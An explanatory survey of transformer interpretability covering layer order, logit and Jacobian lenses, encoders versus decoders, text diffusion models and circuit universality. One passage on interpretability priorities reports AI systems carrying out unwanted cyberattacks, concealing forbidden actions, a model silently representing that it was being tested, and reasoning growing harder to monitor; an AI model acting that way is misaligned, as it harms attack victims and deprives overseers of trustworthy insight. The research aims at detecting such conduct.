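Swapping two neighbouring layers doesn't change the result if each layer would add the same vector with or without the other's contribution in the stream. Swapping neighbours did less damage than deleting a layer, so much of what neighbouring middle layers do seems independent of their order. Lad and colleagues suggest that the residual connections let training build many short, overlapping paths through the network, and that the network can do without any one of them.

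Earlier experiments on vision transformers gave similar results, which suggests that the cause is the architecture rather than anything specific to text. Most such swaps would be impossible in InceptionV1, because its layers differ in width. However, Lad and colleagues swapped only adjacent layers, so a layer from the first third of the network might still fail completely in the last third.

The damage tests are better evidence for sensitive first and last layers with a tolerant middle than for four stages. Even so, the last layers are not sensitive in every model. Swapping the final two ruined Pythia's predictions but left GPT-2's largely intact, and Lad and colleagues could not determine whether GPT-2's training, its wiring or its smaller layers made it more robust. The boundary between building features and making predictions rests on other evidence, much of it from the logit lens.

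### What the logit lens showed in GPT-2

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) introduced the logit lens, which applies GPT-2's output layer to the vectors in its middle layers. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token scores. The lens therefore returns something very close to the input token when applied to the input vector before any layer has changed it, so researchers can track how that token disappears from the lens's output across the layers.

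The input token was usually no longer ranked first after the first layer, so the representations did not change gradually from resembling the input to resembling the output, as one might expect. The early readings were sometimes nonsense and sometimes simple guesses at the next word, before they drifted towards the final prediction. After "model with 175" in a passage about GPT-3, the lens first gave "million" and later a comma, although the correct continuation was "billion". After "an aut", it gave "oreceptor" before settling on "oregressive".

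By the middle layers, the token that the model finally ranked first was often already near the top of the ranking. In one exception, the text contained the words "when people say plasma" twice, and the second "plasma" showed up through the lens only in the last few layers, even though the model could have copied it from earlier in the text. Researchers have since studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated text by copying in this way.

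In an addendum, nostalgebraist qualified the claim that the input suddenly disappears. The original comparison used the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which depends on the distribution it is measured from. When the divergence was measured from the input, the jump after the first layer was much smaller. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, and the first "plasma" was especially well preserved. It is more accurate to say that the stream soon stops resembling the input but keeps enough of it for later positions to use.

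Nothing in GPT-2's design guarantees that the lens will work. A network could rotate its vectors at every layer and reverse the rotation later. It would make exactly the same predictions, but the middle readings would be gibberish. nostalgebraist gives two reasons why training tends to avoid this:

- A residual layer adds to its input, so leaving the existing coordinates alone is easy.
- Training usually penalises the squares of the weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. If the size of a change is proportional to the weights behind it, a change of size 1 in one layer costs 1, but splitting it equally over 48 layers costs 48 × (1/48)², or 1/48.

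More recent evidence is consistent with this. Shone and Dunlap report that MLP units in different layers write to the residual stream in approximately the same coordinates.

As the rotation example shows, the logit lens can also miss progress towards the final prediction if a layer holds it in coordinates that the output layer cannot read. Lad and colleagues found that logit-lens readings get little closer to the final prediction in the first half of a model, and took this as evidence that those layers build features without yet using them to predict. But the same readings would appear if the early layers had made some progress that the lens missed.

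### An encoder followed by a decoder

The stages suggest describing the lower layers as an encoder, which turns text into a representation of what it is about, and the upper layers as a decoder, which turns that representation into the next token. "Encoder" and "decoder" here refer to the direction of the mapping, not to the attention mask, which is the same in every layer. The paper on softmax linear units suggested a similar symmetry, in which early layers join tokens into words and late layers break words back into tokens for output. Lad and colleagues later speculated about it too.

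If this is right, properties of the input as a whole should be easiest to read from the middle layers. Earlier layers have not finished computing them, and later layers can discard information that isn't needed to predict the next token. An image classifier should behave differently, because its last layers help predict a label for the whole image.

Models that generate images token by token are a good test, because the content of an image is so different from the next pixel. In one such model, Image GPT (Chen, Radford and colleagues, 2020, *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*), linear probes for the type of object in the picture became more accurate up to the middle layers and then less accurate. The largest version reached 72% accuracy on ImageNet by combining five layers around the best one.

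VIM, from *Vector-quantized Image Modeling with Improved VQGAN* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2021), predicts codes from a learned image compressor instead of pixels. Probes on its intermediate features reached 73.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 60.3% for an image GPT of similar size. GIVT, a similar later model that predicts continuous vectors, also has its best probe layers in the middle, so this pattern does not depend on predicting raw pixels.

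*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared the layers of several language models by using the vectors from each layer for 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every model, an intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was usually near the middle. The paper found a similar peak in AIM, which predicts the patches of an image in sequence, but not in most of the other image networks it tested. The peak is therefore more likely to come from training a model to predict what comes next than from anything about language.

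The encoder-then-decoder description predicts middle peaks, but any network that gradually builds up a property and then gradually discards it will have a peak somewhere, even without two distinct parts. Interventions are stronger evidence than probes, and Lad and colleagues cite several in which changing a model's representation of sentiment, or of whether a statement is true, had the most effect at about the depth of their second stage. Diffusion transformers such as SiT have a similar profile even though they do not predict tokens. Producing output as detailed as the input may be enough to push abstract content away from the last layers.

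### Where the analogy fails

A typical autoencoder has a narrow middle that forces it to compress its input. A decoder-only transformer has no such bottleneck, because the vector at each position has the same width in every layer. The last position can also draw on the vectors of all earlier tokens, so the total space for representing a text grows with its length. Skean and colleagues found that representations in the middle of such models become less varied, but this compression is learned rather than imposed by the architecture.

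In the stages account, there is also no single layer where the model stops refining features and starts predicting the output. Prediction neurons become common while it is still refining features.

The most important difference is that every position both processes the input and predicts the next word. In the example prompt, the vector above "Germany" has to gather information that will help later positions produce "Berlin", while also predicting the word that follows "Germany". The encoder in a translation system doesn't have to predict the next word, and it finishes processing the whole source sentence before the decoder begins.

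The wiring also limits when one position can use another's results, because a layer's attention receives vectors that have passed through only the layers below it. If a model computes something about Germany in layer 30 of 48, the vector above "is" can use it only from layer 31 onwards. Information that later tokens need should therefore appear fairly early, and the last layers can be used mainly for the prediction at their own position. A result from the top of the stack can return to the first layer only as a generated token.

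### The Jacobian lens

Researchers at Anthropic addressed the coordinate problem in July 2026. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaced the direct reading of a middle layer with an estimate of its eventual effect on the output. Imagine a small change to the vector h_ℓ at layer ℓ and position t. It shifts the final vectors at that position and at later ones, by an amount that is approximately a matrix times the change. This matrix of partial derivatives is called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and 1,000 prompts:

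J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, then applies the output layer to the transformed vector:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)),

where norm is the model's usual final normalisation. If J_ℓ leaves every vector unchanged, the result is the logit lens.

A two-coordinate example shows the difference between the lenses. Suppose the output layer reads "Berlin" from the second coordinate, but a middle layer stores it in the first, as (1, 0), and later layers move it across. The logit lens misses "Berlin" because the second coordinate of (1, 0) is 0. The Jacobian lens detects it because J_ℓ turns the vector into (0, 1). J_ℓ is averaged over many prompts because a single prompt would mix a vector's general tendency to produce a word with how the model uses the vector in that prompt.

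In one demonstration, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting deeply. The model's output was an ordinary count, but in its middle layers the lens gave words such as "halfway", "done" and "thoughts", the first two of which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, the lens gave the next token instead.

nostalgebraist had speculated that GPT-2 converts its input at once into predictions and then refines them. The new results suggest a different kind of middle layer, containing concepts that the model could put into words at some point but may never say. But the lens can return only single tokens from the vocabulary, so it will make any content look like words. Gurnee and colleagues also found most of the model's features outside the part that the lens reads. When they suppressed that part, the model could still write fluently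 and parse its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. They compare it to the global workspace in a theory of human consciousness, a shared store that many separate processes can read, and take no position on whether the model has experiences.

Readings from roughly the first third of the layers were noisy and mostly uninterpretable. Some of this noise probably comes from the tool. The J++ lens, described in *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, October 2026), recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens. It groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group, and largely discards the groups that give poor readings.

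The Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens did not replicate on GPT-2. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that the Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. At the remaining layer, it did better by a rank of 220 to 221. GPT-2 may suit the logit lens because its input and output share one matrix and its layers already use fairly consistent coordinates. Still, the result shows that correcting for a change of coordinates can add more error than it removes.

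### The geometry of the lens in open models

Elie Bakouch's *J-space, open models* applied the method to openly available models. An AI agent, Claude Fable, ran the experiments almost autonomously and wrote most of the article. Bakouch helped with the design but disclaims expertise in the field. The results are therefore best treated as exploratory, though the data are public.

For each layer, Bakouch's project calculated the directions that raise the probabilities of 4,096 common tokens, and used CKA to compare how these directions are arranged relative to one another. The layers of Qwen3-1.7B fell into an early block, a long middle block and a short block near the output, although the number of blocks was not set in advance. Two separate fits of the lens to one model scored about 0.997. Different models compared at the same relative depth scored about 0.5–0.7, so they share much of the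 arrangement but are far from identical.

The same project measured how long a small change at one position keeps affecting later tokens. In six models, at most a quarter of the immediate effect reached the next token, and only 3–6% did for changes in the deepest layers. This fits the wiring argument, since changes near the top have few layers left to influence other positions through. In every model, the share dropped sharply at about 60–70% of the depth. If that drop marks the start of the decoder, the decoder begins somewhat later than the halfway point Lad and colleagues propose, though the two studies measured different things.

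The experiments also tested whether the middle layers hold information for long, as the word "workspace" might suggest. In texts of 128 tokens, the effect of one middle layer in a Qwen model fell only to 56% of its strength between distances of 12 and 96 tokens. In texts of 4,096 tokens, it fell to 26% and kept declining steadily with distance. The early layers had the most lasting effects, which is hard to reconcile with a special store in the middle layers that keeps its contents active. This pattern is compatible with the encoder reading, because information about what the text says should matter to many later tokens.

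### A shift in Anthropic's priorities

The Jacobian lens can show that a model represents Berlin without explaining how the weights retrieved it. Anthropic's interpretability team now favours this sort of tool. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team had moved away from its long-standing main goal of taking models apart completely and describing how their components interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models' cognition at other levels of detail.

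Part of the reason is that a complete account has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text has gone better. Lindsey also gives practical reasons. Models increasingly solve tasks without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving tasks this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also carried out unwanted cyberattacks on real targets and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this behaviour.

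One translation method works much like an encoder and decoder with text in the middle. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the model under study to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from that description. Applied to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but did not say so. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

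Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring the results. The change has a drawback for anyone comparing kinds of network, because establishing whether two models compute something in the same way requires an account of their weights. A description of a vector can only help to establish whether they represent the same thing.

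## Encoders, decoders and text diffusion models compared

GPT-style decoders and BERT-style encoders differ in their attention mask and training objective, but the rest of the network can be identical. Comparing them helps show how much a text transformer's internal organisation depends on the mask and the objective. Text diffusion models are a useful third case because they generate text, as GPT does, but let every token attend to every other, as BERT does.

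### BERT's layers and the classical pipeline

Older language software usually analysed a sentence in a fixed series of steps: labelling the parts of speech, working out the grammatical structure, finding names, deciding who did what to whom, and working out which expressions referred to the same thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained probes for each step on BERT's layers. On average, the most useful layers for each step came in the same order as the steps.

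The paper itself qualified this result by noting that information about grammar was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread over much of the network. It also found that, in individual sentences, the probes' predictions about simple properties sometimes changed in later layers, after other information had resolved an ambiguity. *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) re-examined the evidence and found no conclusive support for a separation by layer. It found stronger regularities when it also considered token position, the stage of training and the random seed.

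Average depths can also make the order look neater than it is. Suppose one property is readable from layers 4 to 18 and another from layers 6 to 20. Their average depths are 11 and 13, even though both are readable from layers 6 to 18. BERT may well tend to represent grammar before meaning, but that is a weaker claim than saying it finishes each step before starting the next.

### Paired encoders and decoders

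The original BERT and GPT models also differ in size, training text and many details of training. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) removed these differences by training the Ettin suite, which pairs an encoder with a decoder at sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in a pair have the same dimensions and learned from the same text, up to about 2 trillion tokens, and differ only in the mask and the objective. For most of its training, the encoder predicted a hidden 30% of the tokens, while the decoder predicted every next token, so the decoder got more training signal from the same text.

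Weller and colleagues then trained each finished model further on the other objective, using 50 billion tokens for most model sizes. The table gives the results at 400 million and 1 billion parameters. Retrieval measures how highly a model ranks relevant passages, and MNLI tests whether it can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The last column gives the average score on ten tasks usually given to decoders.

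| Model | Retrieval (400M / 1B) | MNLI (400M / 1B) | Generative tasks (400M / 1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 42.2 / 43.4 | 91.3 / 91.8 | 48.2 / 50.7 |
| Decoder | 39.9 / 41.7 | 88.2 / 89.9 | 53.1 / 59.0 |
| Decoder retrained as encoder | 41.4 / 43.2 | 87.6 / 89.0 | 48.4 / 52.5 |
| Encoder retrained as decoder | 39.7 / 40.8 | 89.4 / 90.5 | 49.1 / 52.2 |

Each type did best at the tasks associated with it, and often even a larger model of the other type did worse. On MNLI, the encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2, above the decoder with 400 million. Retraining closed most of the gap in retrieval for the larger decoders, but the decoders' MNLI scores fell slightly. The largest retrained encoder made up only 1.5 of the 8.3 points by which it had trailed the decoder on generative tasks.

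The bottom row also shows that a model's first objective can affect its performance even after retraining on another. The retrained encoder and the ordinary decoder ended on the same objective, but the retrained encoder scored higher on MNLI at all six sizes. The retraining used only about 2.5% of the original token count, so longer retraining might remove the difference. Weller and colleagues also cite a contrary result from Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, who found that training first as a decoder and then as an encoder was better in nearly all cases. That study used only 100 billion tokens of pretraining, and Weller and colleagues suspect that decoders had the advantage there because they learn from every token, which matters most when data is limited.

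The generative average combines tests of choosing an answer with tests of producing one, and the encoders compared better with the decoders on the first kind. The encoders generated text by filling in the first of three masked tokens placed at the end of the passage, then repeating the process. The 400-million-parameter encoder beat its paired decoder on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, by 35.6 to 33.6. At 1 billion parameters, the encoder scored only 7.6 on TriviaQA, where the model has to supply a fact, against the decoder's 29.3. The retrained encoder of that size beat the decoder on the multiple-choice test MMLU, by 37.0 to 27.0, but lost on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, by 18.9 to 32.0.

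The training objective also affected choices unrelated to these skills. Encoders chose gender-neutral pronouns more often than decoders trained on the same text. The two types had to be tested differently, though, with encoders filling in a missing pronoun and decoders choosing between whole sentences.

These results concern behaviour, so they do not show which layers or features differ. The pairs would suit a study of that question, since Weller and colleagues released the training data in the order it was used and 236 saved versions of each model.

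The mask has some effect even without training. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (2026) considers the simple case in which attention gives equal weight to every token it can reach. For three tokens, the weights at the three positions are:

- **Encoder:** (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), (⅓, ⅓, ⅓)
- **Decoder:** (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0), (⅓, ⅓, ⅓)

Every encoder position receives the same average, while each decoder position receives a different one. In a more general idealised model, attention output collapses towards a few directions as the text grows, and the decoder's mask slows this collapse. The paper suggests a few strong directions may help an encoder gather information selectively, while extra directions may help a decoder represent many possible continuations. Trained attention is far from uniform, so this explains the Ettin scores only partly at most.

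### The most useful layers in each family

In decoder-only models, the best layers for classifying or clustering texts are often near the middle. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) trained probes on every layer of 25 text models from several families, using 13 datasets, and recorded the depth of the best layer on a scale from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at the end.

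| Family | Median best depth | Middle half of results | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoders | 0.17 | 0.08–0.83 | classification, similarity, multiple-choice questions |
| Decoders | 0.54 | 0.33–0.69 | multiple-choice questions only |
| Encoders | 0.73 | 0.48–0.92 | classification, sentence pairs, similarity |

The medians seem to show that encoders build useful representations later than decoders, but the two were tested on different tasks. Because the causal mask makes it hard for decoders to treat two sentences symmetrically, Batra and colleagues tested them only on multiple-choice questions, which they did not use for the encoders.

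In the encoder-decoders, which have separate parts for reading and writing like the original transformer, changing only the task can shift the best depth considerably. For those trained to restore missing spans of text, last-token probes had a median best depth of 0.08 on classification and 0.38 on multiple-choice questions. This difference is larger than the one between the encoder and decoder medians.

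The best layer also depends on how the token vectors are combined into one. With an average over all tokens, the best layer was in the first third of the network in 61.1% of cases. With CLS, a special token at the start of the text, it was in the last third in 66.8% of cases. This makes sense because an average can use evidence from individual words straight away, whereas the CLS token starts out the same for every text and has to gather evidence through attention. Probes on the average also classified better than probes on CLS in 96.3% of matched comparisons.

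Half of the decoder results also used a CLS readout. If this means the first token, as it does in BERT, the causal mask keeps its vector from including any information about the rest of the question. That would explain why, in all of these cases, a layer in the first third came within one percentage point of the best. The decoder median is therefore weak evidence about which decoder layers are most useful.

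The same problem affects claims about BERT's layers. A probe finds the depth at which a property is easy to read from a particular vector. Probing another vector may give a different depth even though the network's computation is the same.

### How text diffusion models work

A masked diffusion language model hides tokens where an image diffusion model adds noise. For each training passage, the program picks a masking rate t between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability t. The network then has to minimise

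(1/t) · Σ −log p(xᵢ | the partly masked passage),

where the sum runs over the hidden tokens xᵢ. This closely resembles BERT's objective, except that BERT hides a fixed, small share of the tokens. To generate text, the program starts with every token hidden. The network predicts them all, the program keeps some of the predictions and hides the rest again, and the cycle repeats until no gaps remain.

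Most of the comparisons below involve two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. LLaDA-8B's developers trained it from scratch, while Dream-7B's developers started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary decoder-only model. Such a conversion needs little change to the architecture. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) removes the causal mask and keeps the rest of the transformer the same. A decoder's output at each position predicts the next token, so the method also shifts the outputs by one place to line them up with the gaps.

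### Similar layers and skipped layers

Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, measured how much each layer changes the direction of a token's vector. They used the cosine similarity between the token's vectors in consecutive layers. In LLaDA, the similarity stayed above 0.95 through roughly the first 13 of 32 layers and was lowest in the last eight. Qwen2.5 had no such plateau, and neither did Dream, whose profile closely followed Qwen2.5's even though Dream was trained with diffusion.

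The models divided the same way on neighbouring tokens, whose vectors were very similar in LLaDA's early layers but differed noticeably at every depth in Dream and Qwen2.5. Masking could explain part of the similarity in LLaDA, because hidden tokens all enter the network as the same mask symbol. It cannot be the whole reason, because Dream uses mask symbols too.

A layer can make a small change that later layers depend on, so Goel and colleagues also tested the models with some layers skipped. They skipped the layers with the highest similarity, never two in a row, and used two sets of mathematics problems and two of programming problems. The table gives the average share of its original score that each model kept.

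| Model | 2 layers skipped | 4 layers skipped | 6 layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct (32 layers) | 102% | 93% | 92% |
| Dream-7B-Instruct (28 layers) | 85% | 29% | 4% |
| Dream-7B-base (28 layers) | 78% | 65% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (28 layers) | 85% | 43% | 5% |

With eight layers skipped, LLaDA kept 94% of its score on GSM8K as long as no two of them were neighbours. When the researchers dropped that restriction, it kept only 40%, less than the 62% it kept when they skipped eight at random. The network could apparently work without many of its early layers individually, but not without a whole block of them.

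Goel and colleagues credit the diffusion objective with LLaDA's redundancy, but Dream has the same kind of objective and breaks down almost as quickly as Qwen2.5. They reply that Dream's starting weights still influence it after diffusion training. This is plausible because Dream and Qwen2.5 have similar profiles, and it would fit the Ettin result on MNLI. They also suggest that diffusion training made Dream somewhat more robust, since the base version declined more gradually than Qwen2.5. But that Qwen2.5 model was instruction-tuned, so the instruction-tuned Dream is a closer comparison, and it did worse than Qwen2.5 with four layers skipped.

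LLaDA also differs from Qwen2.5 in its training data and number of layers, and it was the only diffusion model in the study trained from scratch. Something specific to LLaDA other than its training objective could therefore have caused the redundancy.

### Sparse autoencoders in diffusion language models

An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so replacing a model's activations with the reconstruction normally makes its predictions worse. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found an exception in two diffusion models, Dream and LLaDA. In the early layers of both models, inserting an SAE that used only a few features at a time could lower the loss. The effect was absent or much weaker in two decoder-only models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, whose SAEs were trained on the same text and also had about 16,000 features.

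One possible explanation is that early activations in diffusion models contain something that interferes with prediction and that a very sparse reconstruction leaves out. Wang and colleagues do not identify it. The SAEs could also have improved predictions by adapting the activations to the collection of text, but then the decoder-only models should have benefited too. The losses are not strictly comparable, since diffusion models predict hidden tokens and decoder-only models predict next tokens.

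Here, unlike in the layer-skipping test, Dream behaved like LLaDA and not like Qwen2.5. The effect therefore does not require training from scratch, so the diffusion objective or the two-way attention is a more likely cause. A network retrained from existing weights can evidently keep some of its original properties while others change.

In a diffusion model, unlike a decoder, some positions hold real tokens and others hold masks, so researchers must choose which positions to train an SAE on. Wang and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each kind. They then added feature directions to the activations at every denoising step to push the text towards a concept, and scored the results on both the strength of the concept and fluency. In the deepest layer tested, the best score was 0.38 for Dream, a diffusion model, and −0.02 for Qwen2.5, a decoder. At a middle layer, Qwen2.5 did slightly better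 (0.14 against 0.11). Dream's higher score in the deepest layer does not necessarily mean that its features are clearer, because repeated passes give the intervention more chances to act on the same positions.

In a decoder, the vectors above a token never change once the model has processed it, because later tokens cannot affect them. In Dream, the SAEs showed that the features at a position kept changing after the program had fixed its token, especially in deep layers. They changed most when the program filled in the most confident predictions first. This order also gave 56–59% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 8% for a random order. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the changing features are related to the better performance, but they only show that the two occur together.

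SAEs trained on the base version of Dream worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned version as SAEs trained directly on it, except in the deepest layer tested. So instruction tuning seems to have changed the activations near the output the most.

### Objective, starting weights and data

None of these comparisons changes one factor at a time.

| Comparison | Mask and objective | Starting weights | Training data |
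|---|---|---|---|
| Ettin encoder and decoder | both differ | both trained from scratch | same |
| Qwen2.5 and LLaDA | both differ | both trained from scratch | different |
| Qwen2.5 and Dream | both differ | Dream started from Qwen2.5 | Dream had further training |
| Dream and LLaDA | same type | different | different |

The attention mask and the training objective always change together, partly because next-token prediction needs a causal mask. But filling gaps does not need two-way attention, since a network with a causal mask can learn to fill each gap using only the text before it.

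Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, examined two pairs with shared starting weights. One was Qwen2.5 and Dream, and the other was LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA, a diffusion model made from it. For each task, they estimated how strongly each connection between components affected the answer and kept the 1,000 strongest. They then calculated the average depth of the components involved,

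Σ ℓ · A_ℓ / Σ A_ℓ,

where A_ℓ is the total influence assigned to layer ℓ. The table gives this depth before and after conversion. It also gives the approximate number of the 1,000 connections that each pair shared, worked out from the paper's overlap scores.

| Task | Qwen2.5 → Dream | Shared | LLaMA-2 → DiffuLLaMA | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out which person received something | 17.5 → 20.4 | 320 | 18.2 → 19.8 | 160 |
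| Give a year later than one in the text | 18.7 → 14.4 | 450 | 17.3 → 11.7 | 100 |
| Combine numbers to reach a target | 16.5 → 4.8 | 16 | 17.1 → 5.3 | 60 |
| Fill a gap using the text on both sides | 13.7 → 3.8 | 370 | 13.1 → 3.9 | 35 |

The strongest components moved to much earlier layers for the last two tasks, which depend on the whole sequence. Two-way attention may be part of the reason, because it lets even the first layer combine information from both sides of a gap. Kong and colleagues also conclude that conversion largely preserves existing pathways when the answer depends on earlier text, but the evidence for this is less consistent. The LLaMA-2 pair shared few connections on any task, and Dream shared more connections with Qwen2.5 when filling gaps than when identifying who received something.

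This may be compatible with Goel and colleagues' finding that Dream's layers still resemble Qwen2.5's, because the two studies measured different things. Goel and colleagues used cosine similarity, which measures how far a layer turns a vector, while Kong and colleagues estimated which components influence a particular answer. Retraining could change which layers' changes matter without much altering the size of those changes. Kong and colleagues also analysed only problems that both models in a pair solved, which for the number task was about 20% of the total. Dream solved 48% of the problems in that task and Qwen2.5 solved 24%, so the comparison leaves out most of the cases in which Dream had improved.

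Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained a 12-layer decoder and a 12-layer diffusion model from scratch on the same 50 million tokens of children's stories, which removes the effects of starting weights and data. The decoder began to overfit after 14,000 training steps, while the diffusion model was still improving at 20,000. This could be because the diffusion model is trained on each passage with different tokens masked each time, but it also had 31.6% more parameters, and Vicentino trained each model only once.

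The models' stories differed too. Of the decoder's 1,000 samples, 99.8% opened with "Once" and 3.3% had a unique five-word opening, compared with 93.4% for the diffusion model. Some of the diffusion model's variety came from samples that started mid-story. Its sampling settings also included a repetition penalty and a higher initial temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. Vicentino did not examine either model's internal activations. Applying Goel and colleagues' similarity measurements to a pair like this would test whether LLaDA's early plateau comes from the diffusion objective or from its training data.

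## Whether different networks learn the same circuit

Two networks can represent the same features and still compute with them differently. Suppose two networks both represent the numbers a and b and must output the larger one. One could compute a + ReLU(b − a) and the other b + ReLU(a − b). Probes for a, b and the larger number would succeed on both, so comparing features would not distinguish the networks. Intervening by removing the ReLU unit would, because the first network would then make errors only when b is larger, and the second only when a is larger.

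Circuits can also agree at different levels. Two networks may follow the same algorithm, or sequence of steps, but use different features or components. They may also use the same features and components at different layers or token positions. Olah and colleagues count circuits as universal only if they share both the algorithm and the features and components.

### Addition on a circle

Circuits are easiest to compare in small networks trained on exact mathematical tasks, where researchers can test every possible input. A common example is modular addition, in which the network receives a and b and must predict the remainder when their sum is divided by n. If n = 7, the inputs 3 and 6 give 2.

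A network can solve this by placing the numbers on a circle. For a chosen frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/n, stored as a cosine and a sine. The network combines the two inputs and gives each candidate answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n).

The correct answer scores 1 because a multiple of n is a whole number of turns. If n is prime, every other answer scores lower. The table gives the scores for a = 3, b = 6 and n = 7.

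| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Using both frequencies increases the correct answer's lead over the best wrong one from 0.38 to 1.60. Frequencies 1 and 3, or 2 and 3, would give the same lead, so no pair is better for this task. With a larger n, two networks could use this method without sharing any frequencies.

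Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the method to other groups. A group is a set of operations in which any two combine into a third, such as the 120 ways to reorder five objects. Each operation a gets a matrix ρ(a), chosen so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), where ab is the combined operation. The score for candidate c is then

trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹),

where c⁻¹ is the operation that undoes c and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. The score is highest when c = ab. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the trace is twice the cosine above. Every finite group has a limited list of basic matrix families, which correspond to the frequencies. Mathematicians call them irreducible representations, a different sense of "representation" from the one used for neural networks.

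Chughtai and colleagues trained simple MLP networks and transformers on seven groups, with four random seeds for each, and concluded that all of them used this algorithm. The network they studied most closely combined reorderings of five objects. When they removed the hidden-layer directions that carried ρ(ab) for one matrix family, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the loss of about 4.8 from random guessing.

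But the networks did not all learn the same matrix families. Across 50 runs on reorderings of five objects, with the same architecture and data, networks usually learned two families but sometimes more, and which ones they learned varied with the seed. They consistently learned the simplest, one-dimensional family first, but did not learn the others in strict order of size. Transformers learned fewer families than the MLP networks, even though they had more parameters. Chughtai and colleagues took these results as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

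### Corrections to the matrix account

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment on reorderings of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. Nearly every unit tested whether the combined reordering belonged to a particular set, called a coset, such as all reorderings that put object 1 in position 5. With five objects there are 25 such tests, one for each object and position, and together they identify any reordering. The researchers found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the one-dimensional family, where matrix multiplication is ordinary multiplication.

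The simplest test is whether a reordering takes an even or an odd number of swaps. Two reorderings combine into an odd one exactly when one is even and the other is odd. A unit can add +1 if the first reordering is even and −1 if it is odd, then do the reverse for the second. The sum is 0 when the result is even, and either 2 or −2 when it is odd. ReLU turns −2 into 0, so a single unit misses half of the odd results.

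This explains why accuracy remained perfect and the loss fell when Stander and colleagues replaced ReLU in trained networks with the absolute value, which treats 2 and −2 alike. The matrix account gives no reason to expect either result.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both earlier descriptions missed part of the structure. In their account, the matrices permute a small set of vectors, much as the symmetries of a tetrahedron permute its corners. A unit built from such a set fits both earlier descriptions.

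Wu and colleagues tested this account with a program that used it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network without testing every input. Of 100 networks trained on reorderings of five objects, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 and guaranteed nothing for about half. A similar program based on the coset account guaranteed nothing for any of them, although that may partly reflect how cautiously the researchers built it. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network they knew could not fit the coset account, and the results again appeared to support that account, so passing those tests was only weak evidence for it.

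The new account also makes the choice of matrix families look less arbitrary. Two of the families for five objects have four dimensions, but networks learn one of them much more often than the other. The more common family needs only five vectors and therefore at least 5² = 25 units, while the other needs ten vectors and 100 units. The seed still determines what a particular network learns, but families that need fewer units appear more often.

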